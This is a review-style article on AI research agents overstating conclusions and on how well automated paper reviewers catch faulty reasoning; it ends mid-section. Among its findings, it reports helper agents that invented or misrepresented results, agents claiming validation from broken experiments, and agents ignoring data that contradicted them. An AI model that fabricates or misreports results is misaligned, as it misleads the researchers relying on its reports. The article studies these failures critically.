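A paper's conclusion may not follow from its experiments even if the paper reports every run, describes its code correctly and gets all its numbers right. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of agents that write and check papers together, suggests that many of the remaining errors are of this kind. Human raters checked five finished papers, some by the team and some by a single agent, and found one wrong number among 618. The most common problem was overreach, in one or two sentences per paper. On the two tasks that both had written up, the team and the single agent each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although the team generated about ninety times as much text. These four papers are too few to compare the systems, and the team's makers have since added rules about stating limits.

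Kosmos, an agent that analyses datasets and searches the literature, has a similar weakness. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three of the agent's reports. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data analysis. Of the statements that combined analysis and literature into an interpretation, they found only 57.9% accurate. The published percentages imply that this was 11 of 19 statements, so the true share could be from about 36% to 77%.

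### Common kinds of overreach

**Crediting a component that nobody tested alone.** In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, the agent has to summarise an ablation table. The baseline scores 61.2, adding module A raises this to 66.2, adding B as well gives 67.2, and adding C gives 67.7. It would be accurate to write that B adds one point on top of A, but not that B is worth one point, because the table covers only four of the eight possible combinations and has no row for B without A. If B alone also scored 66, the two modules would largely do the same job, and A would get the credit only because it was added first.

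**Generalising beyond the tested conditions.** Two papers in the ScientistCrew audit were about the effect of wrong labels in training data. Both studies tested only logistic regression, but one paper's conclusion was about "linear classifiers" and the other's was about "simple classifiers". Another paper's claim that a score "does not improve" was true on average but false for one setting in its table.

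**Reading cause into correlation.** *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. One was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, regulate how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The evidence was a correlation, across 16 cell lines, between each gene's activity before irradiation and the strength of the response. For OGT the correlation was only 0.23, and 34.1% of randomly chosen genes correlated at least as strongly. For CDO1 it was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore consider the claim about CDO1 well supported, but not the one about OGT.

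CDO1 may predict how cells respond to radiation, but that doesn't show that it regulates anything. The response it predicts is typical of one subtype of breast cancer, and the subtype could affect both the gene and the response. To test the causal claim, someone would have to switch the gene off and irradiate the cells again. The audit also reused the data in which Kosmos had found the gene. If Kosmos picked CDO1 for its high correlation, it is less impressive that only 0.39% of genes correlate as strongly, since a search through 10,000 genes would find about 39 that do.

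**Ignoring a control that shows the same effect.** A control repeats the analysis without the supposed cause. Kosmos also proposed that a cell line's ability to repair DNA damage predicts how strongly its p53 genes, which respond to such damage, react to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat measured this ability with the five genes Kosmos had named and found a correlation of −0.40 across four cell lines. They then repeated the calculation with 10,000 sets of five random genes, and 75.6% of these gave a correlation at least as strong, so the repair genes were no better than random genes at predicting the reaction.

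**A null result counts as evidence against an effect only if the study could have detected that effect.** Nusrat and Nusrat overreach when they call the p53 hypothesis false, because their test used only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of these give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other. A perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve, so the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even if the hypothesis were true.

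Suppose an agent trains the invented system from the first section three times with component X and three times without it, and finds a difference of 0.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to +2.5 points, so X could be useless or could account for the whole 1.8-point gain.

In a study of brain cooling in mice, Kosmos found no strong correlation between certain molecules that had increased and their raw materials, so it ruled out the explanation that the brain was making more of the molecules from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contained only the amounts present at one moment. More data of the same type would not settle the question, which requires measuring how fast the molecules form.

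### Right results with wrong explanations

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) tested agents on a particle-physics problem with a known solution. The agents had a simulator of a light detector embedded in ice. Muons and electrons produce light when they pass near the detector, and the agents had to find out whether they could tell the two particles apart by the photons' arrival times.

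The share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first can separate muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and the light from the part of its track that points at the detector arrives almost all at once. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. At 10 metres, the share is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times, another plausible measure, separates the particles only at larger distances.

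Eulig ran 28 episodes with four prompts. The table shows the number of episodes in which the agent's data supported its result, but its explanation either contradicted the data or extended to conditions the data did not support.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Question and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
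| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background with one false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude agents that went wrong with the bare question all made the same mistake. They calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range, which at 10 metres was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and concluded that electron light has the sharper start. The difference arose because the electron events had about eight times as many photons. With so many photons, a few arrive very late and stretch the time range, so most of the others fall into its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data show a sharper start for muons.

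These agents were careful in describing where their measure worked, but they gave the wrong explanation for why it worked. The count of three is somewhat debatable because each agent led with a different measure and reported this one alongside it.

The prompt in episode 19 falsely claimed that electrons have a higher share of early photons than muons. All five agents given this prompt rejected the claim because their data contradicted it. The agent in episode 19 then chose the standard deviation as its main measure, arguing that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the share of early photons as unreliable, although muons had the higher share at all three distances in its table. An agent that corrects someone else's error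 may therefore still miss the same type of error in its own argument.

The five-step procedure required agents to write a section on what could be wrong with their conclusions. This seems to have worked for Claude, but four of the five agents ended up with measures such as the total number of photons and did not explain them, so their papers contained no explanations that could be wrong.

Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict what happens under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, and then checking that prediction. In episode 19, the explanation predicts a clear gap between the particles at 10 metres, but the data show no clear gap. This check exposes four of the seven cases. The other three require a second check, which works only if the checker already knows the correct measure, and nobody does in new research. Eulig designed both checks after classifying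 the episodes, so their success on all seven doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere. An explanation that passes can still be wrong.

The study covers one simulation, older models and one person's classification. Eulig presents it as evidence that the failure exists and does not estimate how common it is.

A larger study suggests that agents often leave their explanations untested. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' records as hypotheses, evidence, tests and so on. In 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it, and in 68% it obtained a result and did not use it. Only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis.

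Unused results were most common in routine tasks with a fixed procedure, where they may do little harm. The tested models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes cruder misreadings. Agents reported "successful hypothesis validation" when the measured error was exactly zero or the reward signal was a placeholder, both of which point to a broken experiment. In another project, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, and beating such a weak baseline would prove nothing. Even in the one project that led to an accepted paper, people had to tone down the claims.

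### Five papers with reproducible numbers

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs of a system in which GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own question, studied it with public data and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the draft with access to the code and records.

Claude reran the analysis behind every draft and reproduced the reported numbers. It still asked for major revisions to four of the five papers, and its main criticisms were about interpretation.

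| Run | Question | Reviewer's leading criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 014 | Can corrected yearly satellite data reveal changes in tree cover? | There was little to correct, so a null result was predictable |
| 015 | What do heat forecasts for single places reveal about several places being hot together? | Much of the answer follows from the mathematics of a 50-member forecast |
| 016 | Should surveys of crop diversity revisit the same locations? | The same database supplied both the truth and the labels used to check it |
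| 017 | How should training points be distributed to map small wetlands? | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results |
| 018 | Do satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water regimes? | Control runs changed the result as much as the real data did |

These criticisms differ in kind. The design largely determined the conclusions about tree cover and heat in advance, though they may well be true. The abstract about small wetlands reports results selectively. Run 018 is the clearest case of a conclusion that did not follow, and its problem was the only one in the series that Claude rated critical.

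The agent in run 018 tested whether embeddings add anything to ordinary data on terrain, surface water and drainage. Each embedding is a list of numbers in which a model summarises a year of satellite observations of one place. Adding them changed the quality of the matches, and the draft's abstract presented this change as the result.

The agent had also planned and run controls. In one, it shuffled the embeddings among the places, so that a wetland received the embedding of some other location. Shuffled embeddings contain no information about the wetland itself, so any change they cause must come from something else, such as chance or the presence of extra variables. Other controls used different random seeds. The controls changed the result about as much as the real embeddings did, so there was no reason to attribute the change to the satellite information.

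Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract. After the review, it restated the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". This correction changed no numbers, and the new wording also avoids the opposite mistake of claiming that embeddings are useless.

The agents accepted all 40 of Claude's criticisms in the five reviews, 11 of them only in part. Their acceptance doesn't prove the criticisms were right, and no human expert checked them or looked for problems Claude had missed. Two other AI models later reviewed the final versions, but they saw only the papers, not the code or records. Still, the five papers are useful evidence because Fujimura did not select them for quality and all five would have passed a check of their numbers alone.

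### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Not all the evidence points towards exaggeration. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, and authors of those papers graded the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw outputs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen a conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. One agent had claimed that its method of controlling a language model's personality traits, which changes the model's weights, had an advantage over a rival method. An AI reviewer asked it to give the rival the same training budget, which was the right control. When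 the agent did so, the advantage disappeared and it dropped the claim.

The team also found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before they reached the final draft. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

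Two papers are too few to show how often agents behave this well, but they do show that agents don't always overstate positive results. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

But the negative results had problems too. The second question was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data, if possible from the model's internal signals. The agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy and gave the paper the lowest possible score. The other paper also received a clear rejection.

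An agent that drops a positive claim after one small test may be making the same mistake as one that keeps it, because the test cannot settle the question either way. Kirgis and colleagues praise agents for honestly dropping such claims, but this overlaps with a behaviour they criticise elsewhere, which is rejecting good ideas on the basis of small or synthetic datasets. An agent's conclusion can still be unsound when it reports its findings honestly.

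An AI reviewer had noticed the problem with the second paper, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Across both projects, the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and rarely designed a better experiment.

### Why this step is hard to check automatically

Some overreach can be detected from the paper's text. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a method that takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, retrieves the evidence for it from the rest of the paper and scores how much the claim overstates that evidence. This method could plausibly catch a conclusion about linear classifiers in general in a paper that tested only one.

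In other cases, a checker needs knowledge that the paper does not contain. A checker could not learn from a table of early photons that the number of photons can distort the measure. The checker has to think of the rival explanation and then work out which experiment would distinguish it from the agent's own. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that trained scientists ask of any result, including a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, and argues that current agents do not reliably ask this unprompted.

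*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to get an agent to consider several possible causes at once when an experiment fails, instead of fixing the most obvious one. Successful experiments need the same treatment, but an agent has less reason to look for other causes when the result is favorable.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no evaluator can tell from a single run, even with its full record, whether the agent's answer depended on the data. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answer, even if only one would have changed its answer had the data pointed the other way. To find out, an evaluator has to change the data and run the agent again.

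Zhang and Li tested Claude agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different option, the agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%, usually without mentioning a conflict.

When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when the names were shown. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but what they already knew about the genes had probably kept them from following it. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict established biology. In a paper, though, such an agent would state a conclusion that its own data contradict.

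Testing a rival explanation can take little work once someone has named it. Nusrat and Nusrat needed only public data and random sets of genes, and Eulig's check takes at most one more simulation. In run 018 the agent had run the decisive controls, so the reviewer only had to notice that the abstract ignored them. If the agent had not thought to shuffle the embeddings, the records would have contained no sign that anything was missing.

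## What automated reviewers catch from the manuscript alone

The AI reviewer that found the unsupported claim in run 018 could read the agent's code and records. Most referees, human or automated, get only the manuscript. That is enough to detect some faulty conclusions, such as a claim about "linear classifiers" in a paper that tested only one kind. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often automated reviewers notice such faults.

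### How an automated reviewer works

The simplest automated reviewer is a language model with a single prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tried a one-sentence prompt asking for a journal referee's report, and another with 978 lines of instructions.

Other systems split the work into steps. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including OpenAIReview, an open-source program that processes a paper one passage at a time. The model receives each passage with the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol's meaning changes several sections later. A last step merges comments about the same problem.

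Zubeldia and colleagues also built a system of their own, Skepthical, which has four specialist modules:

- *General issues*: two models from different companies write separate reports and a third merges them. A fourth model reads the paper freely.
- *Mathematics*: the module picks out key equations and tests them with computer algebra and a program that checks units.
- *Numerics*: the module runs code to find out whether the paper's numbers agree with one another.
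- *Citations*: the module fetches the cited papers and compares them with what the manuscript attributes to them.

Three of Skepthical's modules can check a model's judgment against something else, such as a calculation or a cited paper. Skepthical has no such check for whether a conclusion follows from a table. The general issues module assesses this, relying only on the models' reading of the manuscript.

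### Why researchers plant errors

Developers have often judged automated reviewers by how closely their scores and comments match those of human reviewers, but human reviewers also miss errors. Neither published review of the AI Scientist's workshop paper mentioned that a figure contradicted the text, so a system that imitated those reviews perfectly would have missed the contradiction.

An automated reviewer can evidently distinguish well-received papers from poorly received ones without finding most of the errors in a paper. Nguyen and colleagues first took pairs of machine-learning papers, one well received and one poorly received, and checked whether a system made more comments on the poorly received one. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did so in about 83% of pairs and Reviewer3, a commercial system, in about 80%. The team then planted errors in other papers. OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the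 planted errors and Reviewer3 found 26.5%, partly because Reviewer3 makes only a few comments per paper.

Researchers can calculate a reviewer's recall on planted errors because they know what it should find, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in conference papers and graded each by its distance from the paper's main claims. Their reviewer, which reads a paper three times before it writes, caught over 70% of the contradictions of a main claim in at least one of four reviews. It did much worse on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, naming the exact error in 16% of cases and raising a similar concern in 26%.

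The gap may be partly because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the reviewer was designed for machine learning, and because some withdrawal notes were vague. However, tests on SPOT, a collection of 91 author-confirmed errors in published papers, gave a similar result. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that no model tested in 2025 found more than 21.1% of them.

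### Papers with deliberately broken logic

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) comes closest to testing whether automated reviewers can tell if a conclusion follows. It describes a paper's logic as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's contribution. Dycke and Gurevych then had a language model break one link and adjust the text to fit.

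| Altered part | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses a cause, or drops a condition | A system that beat two groups of rivals now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Adds a claim that no experiment supports | A 5% gain in accuracy comes with a further, invented gain of 7% |
| Result | Weakens or negates a result that a conclusion depends on | A consistency score in a table drops from 0.907 to 0.807 |

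This produced 391 damaged versions of 133 accepted papers. Three researchers examined a sample of 92 and judged that about 90% of the edits made the paper unsound, although they often disagreed about individual cases.

Dycke and Gurevych did not require a review to mention the planted fault, since a referee may have more important things to criticise. Instead they compared the reviews of the damaged and original versions in three respects: the number of remarks about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. But a language model may write a different review after any change to the text. They therefore also made 540 harmless versions, with changes such as British spelling or a few typing errors, and expressed a reviewer's reaction as

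z = |Δ_damaged − Δ_harmless| / σ_harmless

Here Δ is the average change in the review and σ_harmless is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. A z of 0 means the reviewer reacts no more strongly to broken logic than to a spelling change.

None of the automated reviewers reacted significantly to the planted faults on any of the three measures. The reviewers included models such as GPT-4.1 given a single prompt, a multi-agent system, and two models trained on human reviews. The highest average z across the three measures was 0.13. As a control, Dycke and Gurevych constructed reviews that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered the score, and these reached 1.70.

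Dycke and Gurevych suggest that earlier tests with better results relied on errors a model can spot from memory, such as a mistake in a standard formula. To notice broken logic, a model has to compare passages that may be many pages apart. The study can't show whether the reviewers that failed overlooked the relevant passage or read it and missed the fallacy. The prompts also asked for a complete review rather than a search for errors, and most of the models were small or are now old, which may have contributed to the failures.

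The reviewers may still have noticed some faults. Their reviews changed a lot even after harmless edits, and for some systems only about a quarter of the statements in two such reviews matched. With that much variation, the test could easily miss a reviewer that caught one fault in five. The constructed reviews varied much less, so they show only that the test detects a reviewer that catches every fault.

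### A direct count of the faults found

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 of the damaged papers for a simpler test. They counted a fault as found if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

ProReviewer is a small reviewer model with 8 billion parameters. It opens one section or table at a time and selects what to read next. It keeps a log of the paper's claims, marking each as still to be verified, supported, weak or invalid, and every criticism in the final review must cite entries in this log. In one illustration, a paper's introduction includes a claim of robustness "across domains", but the reviewer finds experiments in only one domain.

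| Reviewer | Size of model | Altered finding | Altered result | Altered conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 8 billion | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer | 397 billion | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 397 billion | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 8 billion | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 397 billion | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 8 billion | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
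| CycleReviewer | 8 billion | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer outperforms the AI Scientist's reviewer almost entirely because it catches more altered findings. These are the cases most like overreach, where the text presents a correlation as a cause or omits a condition. The three reviewers that ran on the far larger model found only about one in ten altered findings.

The last two rows also give some evidence about the effect of training. DeepReview and CycleReviewer learned from the same papers and started from the same small model as ProReviewer, but they learned mainly to reproduce example reviews. ProReviewer was also rewarded in further training for specific, technical criticism. ReviewRL had the same rewards but no log and found 17%, so both the training and the log seem to help.

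Even ProReviewer missed almost three quarters of the faults. Fang and colleagues found that it often overlooked inconsistent numbers or accepted claims that reversed cause and effect. In some cases it recorded the problem in its log but left it out of the review.

### Errors that undermine a claim

The detection rates might be low because the models had to write a whole review. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked models only to find the most serious errors. They started with papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that the paper no longer supported one of those claims. The researchers then discarded errors that the same model could find or rated as too easy. After all the filters, about 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained, leaving a benchmark of 713 papers with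 one error each.

Five models each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, in order of seriousness. GPT-5 did best, and its list included the error in 39.1% of papers. It ranked the error first in only 9.0%, so someone with time to check one passage per paper would rarely find it.

The 39.1% is hard to compare with other results. The filters make the benchmark much harder than a random sample of errors, but the scoring is generous, because a model gets credit for pointing to the right passage even if its explanation is wrong. According to the models' own labels, about half of the errors are faulty assumptions and a quarter are in algorithms or proofs. Only 97 of the 713 errors are incorrect or incomplete analyses, the category nearest to a conclusion that does not follow from the results.

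### Stronger models in 2026

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each altered copy contained one error each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Twelve systems reviewed the papers, and three language models decided by majority whether a review had identified each error. The table shows some of the results.

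| Field and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Astrophysics: Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
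| Machine learning: GPT-5.5, long prompt | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| Machine learning: Claude Code, long prompt | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| Machine learning: Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0.0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 11.1% |

The choice of model and prompt mattered more than the architecture. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini. In astrophysics, Skepthical had a statistically significant lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt. A shorter version of that prompt brought GPT-5.5 to 68.9%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

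Tools helped when the reviewer used them. Claude Code, a coding agent, could run programs and download papers under both prompts. With the one-sentence prompt it did neither in astrophysics and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long prompt it wrote 21 multi-line scripts and found 61.0%, including more numerical errors than any other system. It still never fetched a cited paper, whereas Skepthical has to, which probably explains Skepthical's lead on astrophysics citations. In machine learning, the models seem to have learned enough of the literature that they don't need to fetch papers.

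Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested automated reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors in statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisation. The reviewers found a first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting necessary information. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors, but different models found different ones, and all the systems together caught 93.

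Pooling reviews from several systems adds reading time. The eleven systems in the published ranking made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and even GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 per paper to catch seven planted errors. Litvak checked only some of the errors by hand, and a language model matched the comments to the errors, so small differences between systems mean little.

Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that caught 57 errors, was among the best at finding problems with design, statistics and internal consistency. It was among the weakest on causal inference and generalisation, the categories closest to overreach.

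Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from genomics to econometrics. On a subset of 24 papers that the strongest models reviewed, reading passage by passage found 71.6% of the errors, about 12 points more than the 59.8% GPT-5.5 found with a single prompt. The combined findings of six models in OpenAIReview covered 83.3%, which again shows that different models miss different errors. These papers had unusually many errors, though. Across the whole collection, the median paper yielded 46 planted errors, compared with 12 spread over three copies in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues.

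All three tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models may well find more.

### Slips and faulty inferences

A total of 70% or 80% mixes very different errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes two real cases. In one, an AI reviewer noticed that a paper reported a physiologically impossible heart rate because its numbers were listed in the wrong order. Correcting this need not affect any conclusion. In the other, an AI reviewer pointed out that a comparison was trivial, because adding COVID deaths to a total is bound to increase it. No number was wrong, but the comparison couldn't support a conclusion.

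Three quarters of the errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues concern citations, numbers or equations. The other quarter are general issues, ranging from typing errors to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues state that they did not test whether reviewers recognise inadequate experiments, missing controls or poor interpretation, because such faults seldom have a clear right answer. The 81.1% therefore mostly measures consistency checking.

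Nguyen and colleagues did plant faulty inferences. OpenAIReview caught 85.2% of the errors in experimental reasoning, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the logical errors in proofs, but only 47.3% of the changed signs, subscripts and numbers. The wording of the planted errors explains the apparent contradiction with the results on broken logic. One experimental error is a statement that a p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis. Another is an admission that the authors tried several random seeds and reported the best one, which an agent that did this would rarely disclose. Anyone who knows statistics can reject both sentences without reading the rest of the paper.

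| Test | Errors closest to a faulty inference | What the reviewer needs to notice them | Found by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | A misread p-value, a reversed cause, an admitted choice of the best run | Often the sentence itself | 85.2% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | General issues, from typing errors to contradictions | Often two passages that disagree | 84.4% |
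| Xi and colleagues | Altered passages that undermine a main claim, with easy cases removed | The argument around the claim | 39.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | A finding with an unsupported cause or a missing condition | The finding and all the evidence for it | 24% |

The detection rates fall as the reviewer has to take more of the paper into account. Part of the drop is surely due to weaker models, because the best system in the first two rows was GPT-5.5 or used several leading models, while the third row's was GPT-5 and the fourth's was an 8-billion-parameter model. Running GPT-5.5 on the papers from Dycke and Gurevych's study would show how much of the drop is due to the models rather than the task. Until someone does, the high detection rates are good evidence that automated reviewers catch slips and plainly false statements, but weak evidence that they catch conclusions that go beyond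 the results.

### False alarms

A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error, so recall means little without a count of false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and Nguyen and colleagues did not have experts check the comments on unaltered passages.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how often the systems raised false objections by having each one review the unaltered papers as well. A language model picked out the definite objections, and the team's checking system, which combined language models with code and computer algebra, decided which were clearly false. Their false-positive rate is the share of objections that were false, so a low rate means high precision. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the astrophysics papers, of which 2.8% were false, and 99 to the machine-learning papers, of which 4.0% were false. Most other systems stayed below 10%.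 GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, which had the highest recall on the machine-learning papers, raised 69 objections to them, of which 9 (13%) were false.

Objections to a paper's mathematics were the least reliable. Of those the leading systems raised, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An author told that an equation is wrong should therefore redo the derivation before changing anything.

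These rates come from a test that favored the reviewers in two ways. Skepthical's mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, including Skepthical's own, so it could have repeated its mistakes. More importantly for checking conclusions, the count left out objections that were open to interpretation. An objection such as "The ablation does not rule out the larger network as the cause" would probably belong to that group, and the test doesn't show how often such objections are justified.

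Other evidence suggests that precision is a problem in everyday use. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview as a public website, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms, 49 as trivial, 43 as unreasonable demands for detail and 63 as correct but unwelcome. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the overall rate of false alarms is unknown. On SPOT's real errors, no model in 2025 had a precision above 6.1%, although some reports counted as false may have been genuine errors missing from SPOT's list.

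A reviewer can also raise a false alarm by misreporting the manuscript. Two people checked 172 log entries that ProReviewer had cited in its reviews and found that 87.2% were faithful to the manuscript. In the others, the reviewer had typically read the wrong cell of a table, or recorded the numbers correctly but added an explanation that the paper didn't give.

### What no manuscript reader can see

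In the chain that Dycke and Gurevych describe, a careful reader can check the upper links, which connect results, conclusions and findings, mostly from the paper itself because it reports all three. When checking the link between method and results, the reader can judge only whether the described method could plausibly have produced those results, not whether it did.

Many of the worst faults in AI-written papers are in the link between the manuscript and the code and data behind it. The manuscript of the AI Scientist's workshop paper did not reveal that 57% of the data overlapped between training and test sets. A reader of submission 295 at Agents4Science could not know from the manuscript that the submitted code took its energies from a random number generator. Liu and colleagues report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that fabricated papers have won favourable reviews from automated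 reviewers.

Omissions are only partly visible from the manuscript. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration information and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. A good referee would ask about these, but no system did. Even a referee who asks can't tell from the manuscript whether the authors measured one outcome or ten.

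Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the manuscript can ask for a missing control, but cannot know whether the agent already ran it and left out an unwelcome result. Only the records show that. In the test by Luo and colleagues, a language model's verdicts were much more accurate when it had the logs and code as well as the manuscript.

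## Recording the evidence for each claim as the paper is written

All the checks described so far start from a finished paper, and much of the work is finding where each claim came from. The number checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, for example, often could not match a sentence to the entry in the files it referred to. An agent that has just read a result can easily record the result's location. Some research agents are therefore allowed to write a claim only with a pointer to its evidence, and software checks the pointer before the claim enters the paper.

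In the invented example, the agent would have to link "83.0%" to a line in the test log, and "because of component X" to an ablation that removed X. Without such an ablation, it would have to weaken or drop the causal claim. Existing systems enforce links from numbers to logs much more strictly than links from causal claims to ablations.

### How ScientistOne writes a paper

Meng and colleagues at Google built a research agent, ScientistOne, around their Chain-of-Evidence framework, which requires a recorded path from every claim to a source. ScientistOne first reads up to 100 full papers from a scholarly database. It then searches for a solution in several parallel branches and runs ablations on the best one. The writing has five steps:

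1. *Draft.* A language model reads the logs, scores, code and literature summary, and writes an outline of the argument. Every factual claim carries a tag that names its evidence, such as a log line, a citation or an ablation result.
2. *Deterministic check.* A program confirms that the tagged evidence exists and that the headline score equals the score of the best run. It also checks that each baseline either has a source or carries the label "estimated".
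3. *Critic.* A language model looks for problems that the program cannot detect, such as overclaims, contradictions and unfair baselines.
4. *Repair.* A language model rewrites the outline, dropping or softening claims that failed. Steps 2 to 4 run at most twice, and the system gives up on the paper if too few claims have support.
5. *Final text and claim verifier.* A language model turns the outline into a paper, again with tags. Because rewording can introduce new errors, a verifier checks the claims once more. The model then corrects or deletes the ones that failed and removes the tags.

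The verifier checks a number against the tagged log line and the three lines on either side. For a citation, it uses a language model to judge whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. For a description of method, it measures how much its wording overlaps with the tagged part of the experimental log. The verifier has no rule specific to conclusions. Only the critic checks for overclaims, and it checks the outline, not the final text.

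In 15 finished papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed the comparison with their tagged lines. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as a graphics card's memory size that the program mistook for a result. The tags therefore usually lead to roughly the right number, but that number may come from the wrong experiment.

### The audit of 75 papers

To compare ScientistOne with other agents, Meng and colleagues audited finished papers without using the tags. The audit has four parts:

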